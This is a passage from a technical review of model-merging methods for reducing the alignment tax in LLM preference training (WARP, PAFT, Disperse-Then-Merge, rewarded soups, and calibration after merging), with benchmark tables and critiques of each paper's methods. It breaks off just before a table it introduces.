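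The paper's discussion of these results also has errors. According to the text, MT-Bench scores rise as α grows and the benchmark average peaks at α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, but in the published scores MT-Bench rises as α shrinks and the average peaks at α = 5 × 10⁻⁶. None of these settings gives the benchmark average of 42.3 reported for OnDARE in the main results.

At α = 0, the SFT term disappears and OnDARE becomes gradient dropout, as the team points out. The gradient-dropout baseline used the same drop rates as OnDARE, so it is the most informative comparison in the paper. If α works as printed, the two methods should give nearly the same results. But OnDARE's benchmark average was 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points higher on the three models, in order of size. In the test of α on the smallest model, OnDARE with α = 10⁻⁷ scored 39.2 and gradient dropout scored 42.1.

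Chance and tuning may be enough to make two nearly identical methods differ by a point or more, in which case most of the gaps in the main results mean little. Alternatively, the methods may drop entries at different stages, for example one from the raw gradient and the other from the finished update. Or the SFT term may be much larger than the formula implies. Running OnDARE's code at α = 0 and at the recommended α, with several random seeds each, would distinguish between these explanations.

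### Merge frequency, β and other training methods

To compare merging during training with merging at the end, the team built a version that merges every *K* updates and runs ordinary AdamW in between. At each merge, it sums the last *K* changes, drops some of the entries and adds the SFT term. On the smallest Qwen model, they tried *K* = 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200. MT-Bench scores fell towards AdamW's as *K* grew, while the benchmark average fell less. They concluded that frequent merging matters more for reward than for preventing forgetting.

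A single merge on the last step is not equivalent to offline merging when α is tiny, although the team treats it that way. An offline average might give the SFT model a weight of 0.2 or 0.5, whereas a single merge here would add less than a millionth of the SFT weight difference to an ordinary DPO model and drop part of what DPO had changed. A larger *K* also means less frequent dropping. The experiment therefore shows that frequent dropping went with higher MT-Bench scores on one small model, but it does not compare online and offline merging.

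Dropping part of each update also strongly limits how much the weights change by itself. Training stayed stable on this model when the optimizers discarded 99.95% of each update. If the entries were chosen at random, one pass of 480 DPO updates at that rate would leave about four-fifths of the weights unchanged.

This may explain the results with a weaker KL penalty, which in DPO means a lower β. The team compared OnTIES with AdamW on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of β. At β = 0.1, the two optimizers scored about the same. At lower values, OnTIES had a clearly higher benchmark average, and at β = 0.001 its MT-Bench score stayed above 6.9 while AdamW's fell to 6.25. The starting model scored 6.97, so OnTIES prevented damage but probably didn't gain any reward. The team takes this as a sign that online merging and the KL penalty complement each other. But an optimizer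 that drops most of each update would protect the model in much the same way without merging, and the experiment didn't include a gradient-dropout run for comparison.

The team also tried two other preference-training methods on the same model, KTO and IPO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

| Training method | Optimizer | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
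|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | AdamW | 58.1 | 7.06 |
| IPO | OnDARE | 57.0 | 7.09 |
| IPO | OnTIES | 57.3 | 7.34 |
| KTO | AdamW | 58.3 | 7.18 |
| KTO | OnDARE | 58.6 | 7.46 |
| KTO | OnTIES | 59.3 | 7.42 |

With KTO, both optimizers improved both scores. With IPO, they lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 and 0.8 points, so online merging does not reliably protect abilities across training methods. OnTIES with IPO gained reward and lost ability, which is a normal trade-off. OnDARE also lost ability, but its gain in reward was smaller than the judge's noise.

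### Merging after each round

Merging less often allows much larger merges, because training has time to recover from each one. Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, Elastic Reset, in 2023. It starts each new round of training from a moving average of the model's earlier weights. This average lags behind the latest model, so each reset undoes part of the recent change.

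In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) also merged in rounds, combining three kinds of averaging. They trained Google's open model Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that makes each sampled answer more or less likely according to its reward. One round works as follows.

1. Make two copies of the starting model and train each for several thousand updates, with the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty compares each copy with a moving average of its own weights instead of with the SFT model.
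2. Take each copy's weight difference from the starting model and merge the two with SLERP, one layer at a time.
3. Average the result with the starting model, giving the merged model a weight of λ = 0.3. The next round starts from this average.

After the last round, the team averages the latest merged model with the original SFT model at a range of λ values, producing a Pareto front of models to choose from.

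#### The moving anchor

After every update, the moving average is recalculated as 99% its old value and 1% the current model. (The paper gives 1% in its general settings but 10% for the experiment on the anchor.) At 1%, the starting model still makes up 37% of the average after 100 updates, but only 0.004% after 1,000. A run lasts up to 9,000 updates, so for most of it the penalty compares the model with an average of itself over roughly the last hundred updates. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes but puts no firm limit on how far it can move from the starting model.

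With the usual fixed SFT anchor and β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 let it reach −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 within about 1,000 updates, and the team stopped the run. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 reached higher rewards than the fixed anchor and matched or beat it at any KL divergence.

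#### Why SLERP raised the reward

The two copies' weight differences were nearly at right angles, although their training differed only in the order of the prompts. Merging the copies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either copy alone, with a slightly higher KL divergence. A linear average had less effect on the reward but lowered the KL divergence.

A simple model would produce this pattern. Suppose each copy's weight difference has a small part that both copies share, which earns the reward, and a larger part specific to that run, which mostly adds KL divergence. A linear average leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the run-specific part to 0.71 of its length. When the two weight differences are at right angles, SLERP multiplies each by 0.71 instead of 0.5 before adding them, so the run-specific part keeps its full length and the shared part grows to 1.41 times its original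 length.

For weight differences of equal length, SLERP therefore goes 1.41 times as far as the linear average in the same direction. The later step back towards the starting model can undo this, since SLERP followed by λ = 0.3 gives the same weights as a linear average followed by λ = 0.42. SLERP can extend the front to higher rewards, but the two recipes produce almost the same models along the rest of it. The equivalence is only approximate in practice because the angle may vary between layers.

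#### Rewards and computation

Ramé and colleagues averaged the merged model with the SFT model at λ values from 0 to 1. At the same KL divergence, the averages had a higher reward than any checkpoint from either training run. Lin and colleagues had also found that averaging beat early stopping, but with a different model and training method, and using benchmark scores instead of KL divergence. Merging more copies, up to five, further improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. More rounds also improved it, though the gains became smaller.

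The reward scores may be unreliable. The team used the largest reward model it had, so it had no stronger one to check the results, and it warns that this reward model is accurate only near the SFT model. As an outside check, it compared the answers with those of three models from the company Mistral. Each comparison scored 1.5 points for "much better", 1 for "better" and 0.5 for "slightly better", with negative points for losses.

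| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Merging beat the single run against every opponent, but the gains were modest and stopped after the third round. A rise of 0.1 is equivalent to a fifth of the comparisons changing from a tie to "slightly better".

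WARP's three rounds also took 46,000 updates in total, about five times as many as the single run. The first round had two runs of 9,000 updates, and the next two rounds each had two runs of 7,000. The runs within a round can train at the same time, so training time increases less than computation does. Still, some of WARP's lead could come from more training. It could be tested against a single average with the SFT model at the end of one long run, which would take much less computation.

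### Why KL divergence is not a tax

Ramé and colleagues measure forgetting by the KL divergence from the SFT model, which reflects how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, whether the change is harmful, harmless or useful. Suppose the SFT model opens half of its answers with "Sure" and the aligned model opens all of them that way. That alone adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence, even though the model has lost no ability.

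The team measured KL divergence on conversation prompts, where the average can also hide a serious loss. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a translation, and the model produces nonsense there with a KL divergence of 50, the average rises by only 0.05. A benchmark of French sentences would show the damage clearly. InstructGPT's alignment tax is a real example of such a loss, because a much stronger KL penalty did not fully remove it.

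The team notes that moving back towards the SFT model lowers the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, but this is to be expected for almost any two models that are close together. KL divergence is zero at the SFT model and can't be negative, so near that point it grows roughly with the square of the distance, while reward usually grows in proportion to the distance. At λ = 0.3, the average would keep about 30% of the reward gain and 9% of the KL divergence, whether or not any ability had been lost or recovered. Beating the training runs' own checkpoints on the KL–reward front is a better sign that averaging helps, because those checkpoints are available without merging.

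Ramé and colleagues also report standard benchmarks for the model from the third round.

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (Python programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning questions) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

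WARP scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six tests, by as much as 11 points, but Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate Google release, not the SFT model that WARP started from. The two models may differ in their fine-tuning data, reward model and length of training, any of which could affect mathematics scores. WARP's 66.8 on GSM8K would be a tax if the SFT model had scored 70, but a gain if the SFT model had scored 60. Measuring the tax would require the SFT model's scores on the same six tests, and measuring what merging contributed would also require the scores of a single unmerged run.

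## Can models be trained in parallel and fused afterwards?

WARP trains copies of one model in parallel on the same reward. Each copy can instead be given a different objective or a different part of the data. This could reduce the alignment tax, because preference training can't overwrite what supervised fine-tuning taught if the two run on separate copies. However, the two sets of changes may interfere with each other when the copies are merged. In 2024, a Salesforce team tried this approach in *PAFT* and reported higher benchmark scores than with the usual sequential training. The team did not measure reward for the models it compared, and it left out an obvious comparison, a single model trained on everything at once. Other groups have compared merging with such a model, and which does better depends on the merging recipe, the model and how much effort went into the data mixture.

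### Two adapters from one base

PAFT uses LoRA, so each training run produces an adapter, a compact set of weight changes that can be added to the base model. One adapter learns by supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 generated. The other learns by DPO on UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-rated answers that the Qwen team also used. Both start from the same pretrained base. In the simplest kind of merge, the final weights are

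$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,\delta_{\text{SFT}} + b\,\delta_{\text{DPO}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\delta_{\text{DPO}}$ are the two weight differences from the base, and $a$ and $b$ set how much of each to add. Setting both to 0.5 gives the plain average.

DPO usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. In parallel training it starts from the pretrained base, so the merge works only if DPO's changes still suit a model that has also had supervised fine-tuning.

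### Sparse changes, dense changes and collisions

The team counted how many entries in each weight difference were smaller than 0.00001. Most of the DPO changes were that small, but far fewer of the SFT changes were. Their concern was that many unimportant SFT changes would blur the few DPO changes that matter. They therefore added an L1 penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + c\,\lVert \delta_{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1$$

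The last term is the penalty, with a strength $c$ of 0.0001 or 0.001. It pulls every entry towards zero with the same force, so entries that do little to lower the loss end up at or near zero. With the penalty, over 90% of the SFT changes fell below the threshold.

The invented example below shows a collision, in thousandths. It assumes that the penalty moves every SFT change two units towards zero.

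| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO change | 0 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| SFT change | 5 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| SFT change with the penalty | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with the penalty | 3 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Without the penalty, small SFT changes remove a third of one DPO change and half of the other. With it, the merge keeps both DPO changes in full, but the largest SFT change shrinks from 5 to 3. So the penalty also reduces the total amount of supervised fine-tuning in the merge. Merging an ordinary SFT adapter at half strength would show how much of the benefit comes from sparsity and how much from less fine-tuning.

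The threshold also can't distinguish a sparse adapter from one whose changes are all small. Developers usually run DPO at a much lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, which might by itself explain the difference. The Salesforce team says it does not know why DPO produces sparse changes.

Overlap between two adapters does not have to cause harm. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, one on easy and one on harder tasks in simulated apps. About 65% of the changed entries overlapped, but their signs agreed about as often as chance would predict, so about as many entries reinforced each other as cancelled. The two weight differences were almost at right angles, with a cosine between 0.06 and 0.10, so adding one adapter takes almost nothing away from the other along the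 other's direction. In the invented example, every overlapping entry conflicts and the cosine is −0.47.

The Salesforce team measured the size of the changes but not the angle between the adapters, so it is unclear how much the adapters conflicted. Even a small cosine between them would not rule out conflict. McClendon points to earlier work in which two weight differences had a small overall cosine but overlapped heavily in their most important directions.

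### PAFT on six benchmarks

The main tests used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six benchmarks: ARC, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids repeating popular misconceptions.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, L1 penalty | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, L1 penalty |
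|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 60.85 | – | 62.23 | – |
| SFT only | 60.65 | 60.55 | 62.51 | 62.83 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.47 | 63.87 | 58.77 | 58.93 |
| Parallel, linear average | 64.17 | 64.09 | 65.28 | 65.17 |
| Parallel, SLERP | 63.90 | 64.23 | 65.52 | 65.60 |
| Parallel, task arithmetic | 64.74 | 64.95 | 65.84 | 66.30 |
| Parallel, TIES | 58.93 | 65.24 | 61.13 | 66.02 |
| Parallel, DARE with TIES | 57.26 | 64.79 | 60.88 | 65.73 |

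The paper's headline score of 65.24 came from Mistral-7B with the penalty and TIES. DPO alone scored 63.33 on the same model. The team reports a relative gain of over 2% against both DPO alone and the sequential run, which amounts to 1.9 percentage points over DPO alone and 1.4 over the better sequential run. Given the sizes of the six tests, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the winning merge is also the best of ten on that model.

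More than four-fifths of the gain over DPO alone comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 45.0 to 54.5. The merged model scored slightly lower than DPO alone on MMLU and GSM8K.

The team also says that the penalty helped under every merging recipe, but it slightly lowered the scores of the linear averages on both models. When the team replaced DPO with ORPO on Llama-3, the penalty lowered the score under three of the five recipes. The penalty had a large effect only on the two recipes that use TIES, which produced models worse than the untuned base without it. TIES settles sign conflicts in favor of the larger change, so large SFT changes may have overridden the DPO ones. That can't be the full explanation, because these merges also scored below SFT alone. For task arithmetic, the penalty raised the score by at most half a point.

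The Mistral comparison is more trustworthy than the Llama-3 one, where the sequential baseline looks faulty. The Llama-3 results appear to show a much bigger advantage for parallel training, of over 7 points with task arithmetic. But the four sequential versions, which used DPO or ORPO with and without the penalty, all averaged between 58.7 and 58.9 and scored nearly the same on each individual test. Two different preference methods are unlikely to do almost exactly the same damage, so a shared setup problem seems more likely than an alignment tax.

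### What the PAFT results leave out

On Mistral, there was hardly any alignment tax to avoid, since the sequential model scored an average of 2.6 points above the pretrained base. The team attributes the merged model's lead to sequential DPO discarding much of what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning alone had not raised the average, so these benchmarks give little evidence that it taught the model anything DPO could have discarded.

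The six benchmarks also do not measure whether people would prefer the model's answers. TruthfulQA comes closest, because GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback covered honesty among other things. The gain on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect stronger alignment rather than recovered ability.

The team did report AlpacaEval results for two other PAFT models, which it had entered on a public leaderboard. After correction for answer length, the 7-billion-parameter model won 30.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 and the 70-billion one won 38.6%, which shows that a merged model can be good at chat. They were built on different base models, and the AlpacaEval comparison includes no sequential or DPO-only version of either, so the scores don't show what merging contributed.

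PAFT therefore reports single points on the ability axis and does not trace a reward-tax front. Tracing the front would take little extra work because both adapters already exist. Researchers could vary $b$ with $a$ fixed, score each merge with an independent judge, and plot the results next to those of sequential models trained with several KL penalties.

### Splitting the data

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, trained every copy on the same objective but different data. The alignment tax they studied arises in instruction tuning, before any preference training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TÜLU-V2-mix, about 326,000 examples from eleven collections, and found that scores on exam and reasoning questions eventually fell as the data grew. Neither filtering out low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining data stopped the decline.

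They suspected that the model was learning quirks of the dataset. After each tenth of the data, they divided the drop in loss on the training examples by the drop on held-out ones. This ratio rose from about 1 to nearly 20, so by the end the model was improving almost only on examples it had seen. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern, though, and the ratio does not show that dataset quirks caused the lower benchmark scores.

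Their remedy has three steps:

1. Split the data at random into four parts.
2. Train a separate LoRA copy of the base model on each part.
3. Average the four copies with equal weights.

Each copy should learn to follow instructions but pick up different quirks. Averaging would then keep the shared change and shrink the quirks, as it does with the run-specific changes in WARP. Total training is about the same as for one model on all the data.

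| Model and test | Pretrained base | One model, all data | Four parts, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, average of nine tests | 30.1 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 46.0 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.0 | 38.5 | 43.5 |
| Baichuan-2-7B, MMLU | 54.3 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Baichuan-2-7B, OpenBookQA | 30.6 | 28.8 | 31.0 |

On Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning beat the pretrained base on all nine tests, so the tax there is a fall from an earlier peak rather than the usual fall below the base. Baichuan-2 did fall below its base on MMLU, and splitting the data recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The merged Llama-2 model improved on chat quality as well as the tests, with its MT-Bench grade rising from 4.86 to 5.19.

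Grouping similar examples together did not clearly beat splitting the data at random, and neither TIES nor DARE beat plain averaging overall. But the method needs enough data to split. With LIMA, which has only 1,000 examples, the merged model scored 0.45 points lower on MMLU than a single model.

Fu and colleagues show that merging four copies beats one fully trained model, but they don't show that it beats stopping training earlier. Each copy trains for only a quarter of the steps, and averaging further reduces the distance from the base, so the merged model probably ends up closer to the base than the fully trained one. If benchmark scores fall late in training, being closer to the base could by itself improve the merged model's scores. However, an L2 penalty, which also keeps the model near the base, averaged only 33.0 on the nine tests, which is evidence against this explanation. Averaging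 the single model with the base at several values of λ would test it more directly.

### One model trained on everything

PAFT lacks a control like the single fine-tuned model in that experiment. The equivalent would be one run that alternates between supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and DPO on UltraFeedback. Studies of safety training have made similar comparisons.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere used Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in six languages. They trained one model on general data, another on safety data and a third on a mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the first two. GPT-4 judged how many answers were harmful and how often each model's answers beat Aya 23's on general prompts. These are the results with DPO.

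| Model | Reduction in harmful answers (%) | Win rate on general prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety data | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures, and the team concludes that merging is more effective than mixing. But the model trained only on safety data also beat the mixture on both, by a wide margin on safety, and is on the front with the SLERP and DARE-TIES merges. A 15% share of safety data was evidently a poor choice for this model, and a mixture with a larger share might have matched the merges. The team tried five blending values for most of its merges but only one mixture.

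With SFT models instead of DPO models, SLERP again beat the mixture on both measures. The other three merges were more harmful than the mixture, by 0.5 to 11.4 points. The general win rate also measures how good GPT-4 judges the answers to be, so the experiment provides little evidence about retained abilities such as translation.

In a separate paper whose title also begins *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups by what the annotators had rated, and trained a DPO model on each group. They compared merges of these five models with single models trained on three kinds of mixture. The best mixture used Hummer, a method that selects data by measuring conflicts between preference datasets. The table gives the average percentage gain over the starting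 model across the three goals.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest data mixture | +3.85 | +0.18 |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | +10.16 | +1.53 |
| Plain average | +7.39 | +0.04 |
| TIES | +0.49 | +0.99 |
| TSVM | +13.00 | +2.45 |
| RESM | +14.97 | +3.36 |

TSVM breaks each layer's weight difference into its strongest directions and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. RESM, the team's own method, also reweights the directions and varies how many it keeps in each layer. In the published figures, only these two of the thirteen merging recipes beat the best mixture on both models, and the plain average did worse than that mixture on both.

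Some of those figures contain errors. On Llama-3, Hummer's published averages do not match its individual test scores, which imply a gain of about 8.8%. On Mistral, a similar error puts the gain from DELLA, a version of DARE that accounts for the size of each change, at 0.5% instead of about 1.8%. With these corrections, a few more merges slightly outperform the mixture, but the plain average still does worse.

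Most of the Llama-3 gain comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The harmlessness score combines OR-Bench with a safety test. Merging with TSVM mainly made the model less likely to refuse, raising its OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 67.8 while its safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.4.

The helpfulness score is the most relevant to the alignment tax, because it averages eight tests that mostly cover mathematics, code and exam questions. Neither RESM nor the best mixture consistently retained more ability. The best mixture scored higher than RESM on Llama-3 (about 60.1 against 59.6, using the individual test scores) but lower on Mistral (42.5 against 43.2).

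### Merging across rewards

*Rewarded soups* is the best-known method for merging models trained on different rewards. It starts several copies from the same weights, trains each on its own reward, and then averages them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each $w_i$ represents how much one reward matters to the user. Changing the $w_i$ produces models with different trade-offs between the rewards, without more training. With two rewards, merging can cover eleven different trade-offs with two training runs, whereas training a separate model on each mixture of the rewards takes eleven. Needing fewer runs can be worthwhile even where training on a well-tuned mixture scores slightly higher.

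That front shows the trade-off between rewards, so all the models on it could have the same alignment tax. Including the SFT model in the sum would address both problems together. For example, a merge with weights of 0.2 for the SFT model, 0.5 for a helpfulness model and 0.3 for a safety model would balance the rewards and partly return to the SFT model.

Yang and colleagues found that rewarded soups gained 9.60% on Llama-3 and lost 0.16% on Mistral. Each result comes from a single merge, so neither tests the method's main advantage, which is being able to choose the balance after training.

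### When merging beats mixing

Most of the later comparisons come from ordinary task training, so they bear on the alignment tax only indirectly. Whether merging beats mixing the training data may depend on model size. Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, trained models to write code and to summarize it. With Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter code model, the model trained on mixed data performed 1.3% worse than separate specialists, and the best merges performed about 7% worse. At 7 billion parameters, the best merge performed 2.1% worse and the mixed-data model 2.6% worse. With DeepSeek's code models, mixing also worked better at the smaller size and merging at the larger one.

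The team attributes this to a stronger correlation between the two tasks' weight changes in the small models. That explanation is doubtful, because two models that change the same weights in the same direction should be easy to average. With only two sizes in each family, the correlation may accompany model size without causing the result. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen result also compares the best of four merges with one mixture, and the gap is half a point.

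At 8 billion parameters, McClendon found that reinforcement learning raised the share of completed tasks from 6.6% to between 12% and 16%, but the merged models, the specialists and a model trained jointly on both kinds of task were statistically indistinguishable. With 168 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

Training length may explain why the ranking of recipes changes so much between studies. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion parameters for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. Plain averaging got much worse when the specialists had overfitted, while recipes that drop part of each weight difference performed best when the specialists were trained well past the lowest validation loss. A ranking from one training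 length may therefore not hold at another, and PAFT compared recipes using one training setup for each base model.

Two further results suggest alternatives to training on one data mixture or merging once at the end. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in tests on Llama-3.2-3B, merging task-specific models repeatedly during training beat a single final merge with all four merging methods tried, including TIES and DARE. Merging can also improve models that were already trained on mixed data. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on the same tasks in different proportions. The two models averaged 22.83 and 22.97 on six benchmarks, and the plain average of their weights scored 24.08.

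## Does merging also restore calibration and variety?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Pretrained models usually come close, but post-training tends to make them overconfident and repetitive. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, released in October 2025 and published in 2026, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier count both changes as part of the alignment tax. They report that merging undoes some of the damage and can make the merged model more accurate than either of the originals. Their merged models were less overconfident than the post-trained ones, and some of the accuracy gains on one large benchmark look real. But the merged models with the largest gains lost much of their ability to follow instructions, and adjusting a single number, the temperature, may provide some of the same benefits without merging.

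### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups that are each 10 percentage points wide. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is usually the probability the model gives to the option it chooses.

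Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 95% confident in five of its answers and gets three of them right (60%), a gap of 35 points. It is 55% confident in the other five and again gets three right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If the model were 60% confident in all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the four wrong ones. For a model that is overconfident in every group, the ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy.

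### What post-training does to confidence

Hu and colleagues used released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The instruction-tuned models had been through all of post-training, so the results can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from preference training alone.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with up to ten options each, post-training lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.02 to 0.53. ECE rose in every model tested, and the increase ranged from about threefold in Llama-3.1-8B to 27-fold in Gemma-3-4B. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

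In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six pairs of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the formatting that distinguishes the user's text from the assistant's. On MMLU, post-training raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the template added another 0.03. These values are not comparable with the MMLU-Pro values because they scored the model's confidence in all four options instead of only the chosen one.

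In each of their three model families, the larger model's ECE rose by about half as much as the smaller one's, or slightly less. For Llama 3.1, the total increase was 0.10 at 8 billion parameters and 0.05 at 70 billion. Larger models may therefore have less lost calibration for merging to restore.

### Calibration against instruction-following

Hu and colleagues merged each pair at nine ratios, from λ = 0.1 to 0.9, mainly with SLERP. Linear averaging and a combination of DARE and TIES gave similar accuracy and calibration. The table shows SLERP merges for the two largest models. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The MATH column covers only the hardest problems in that test.

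| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro (%) | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| | 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| | 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 (base) | 49.4 | 0.04 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
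| | 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.22 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| | 0.7 | 51.0 | 0.28 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| | 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.34 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| | 1 (instruction-tuned) | 47.8 | 0.48 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

The best MMLU-Pro scores are 4.4 and 4.1 points above those of the instruction-tuned models, but only 1.9 and 2.5 points above those of the base models. The same two merges lost 36 and 29 points on IFEval, and 17 and 10.5 points on MATH.

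Hu and colleagues say that λ = 0.5 is a good default across benchmarks. That may be true for multiple-choice tests, but few people would choose a chat model that follows instructions only half of the time. The merge at 0.5 dominates the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration, but not when IFEval is included.

For these two models, λ = 0.9 is a much better tradeoff. The 12-billion-parameter merge gained 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, reduced its ECE by 0.10 and lost only 0.9 points on IFEval. The 27-billion merge gained 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, reduced its ECE by 0.14 and lost 3.0 points on IFEval. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Other model families lost far more on IFEval at the same ratio, with drops of 15 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Llama-3.1-8B.

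### A suspicious jump

Llama's loss is odd because slightly more than half of the total rise in IFEval from the base model comes in the last step, from λ = 0.9 to the instruction-tuned model. That step adds 34 points, whereas the step before it adds 7. Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro stays between 0.05 and 0.06 from the base to λ = 0.9, then triples to 0.19. For Gemma-3-12B, the last step adds 0.10 to the ECE, whereas the step before it adds 0.035 and the step after it, to λ = 1.1, adds only 0.015.

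Each step changes the weights by about the same amount, so a jump between the last merge and the released model suggests that the two may have been evaluated under different conditions. For example, the instruction-tuned models may have used their chat templates while the merges did not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's ECE by 0.05, so it might explain part of the jump. The jump could also be real, since a small change in weights can sharply change a network's behavior. To find out, one could pass the instruction-tuned weights through the merging script at λ = 1 and evaluate them exactly like the merges.

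Some IFEval scores look wrong for another reason. For linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B, the score falls from 50% at λ = 0.5 to 33% at 0.6. The SLERP merges at those ratios score 51% and 53%, though their weights should be almost the same as those of the linear merges.

The jump matters most for the Llama results. At λ = 0.9, the merge had an ECE of 0.074 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, compared with 0.198 for the instruction-tuned model. If the conditions did differ, much of this improvement may not come from merging. Among the Gemma-3-12B merges, ECE on MMLU-Pro grows almost in proportion to λ, by roughly 0.045 per step. Lowering λ therefore reduces overconfidence steadily, and no intermediate value gives the best calibration.

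### Do the merges beat both parents?

Hu and colleagues picked the ratio that scored best on each benchmark, then reported the gain on the same questions. They describe no separate validation set and give no error bars. If nine models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Merges that differ only in their ratio give many of the same answers, so the real bias is probably smaller.

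One way to check for this bias is to use λ = 0.5 everywhere instead of picking the best ratio. The table gives each SLERP merge's lead over its better parent, in percentage points.

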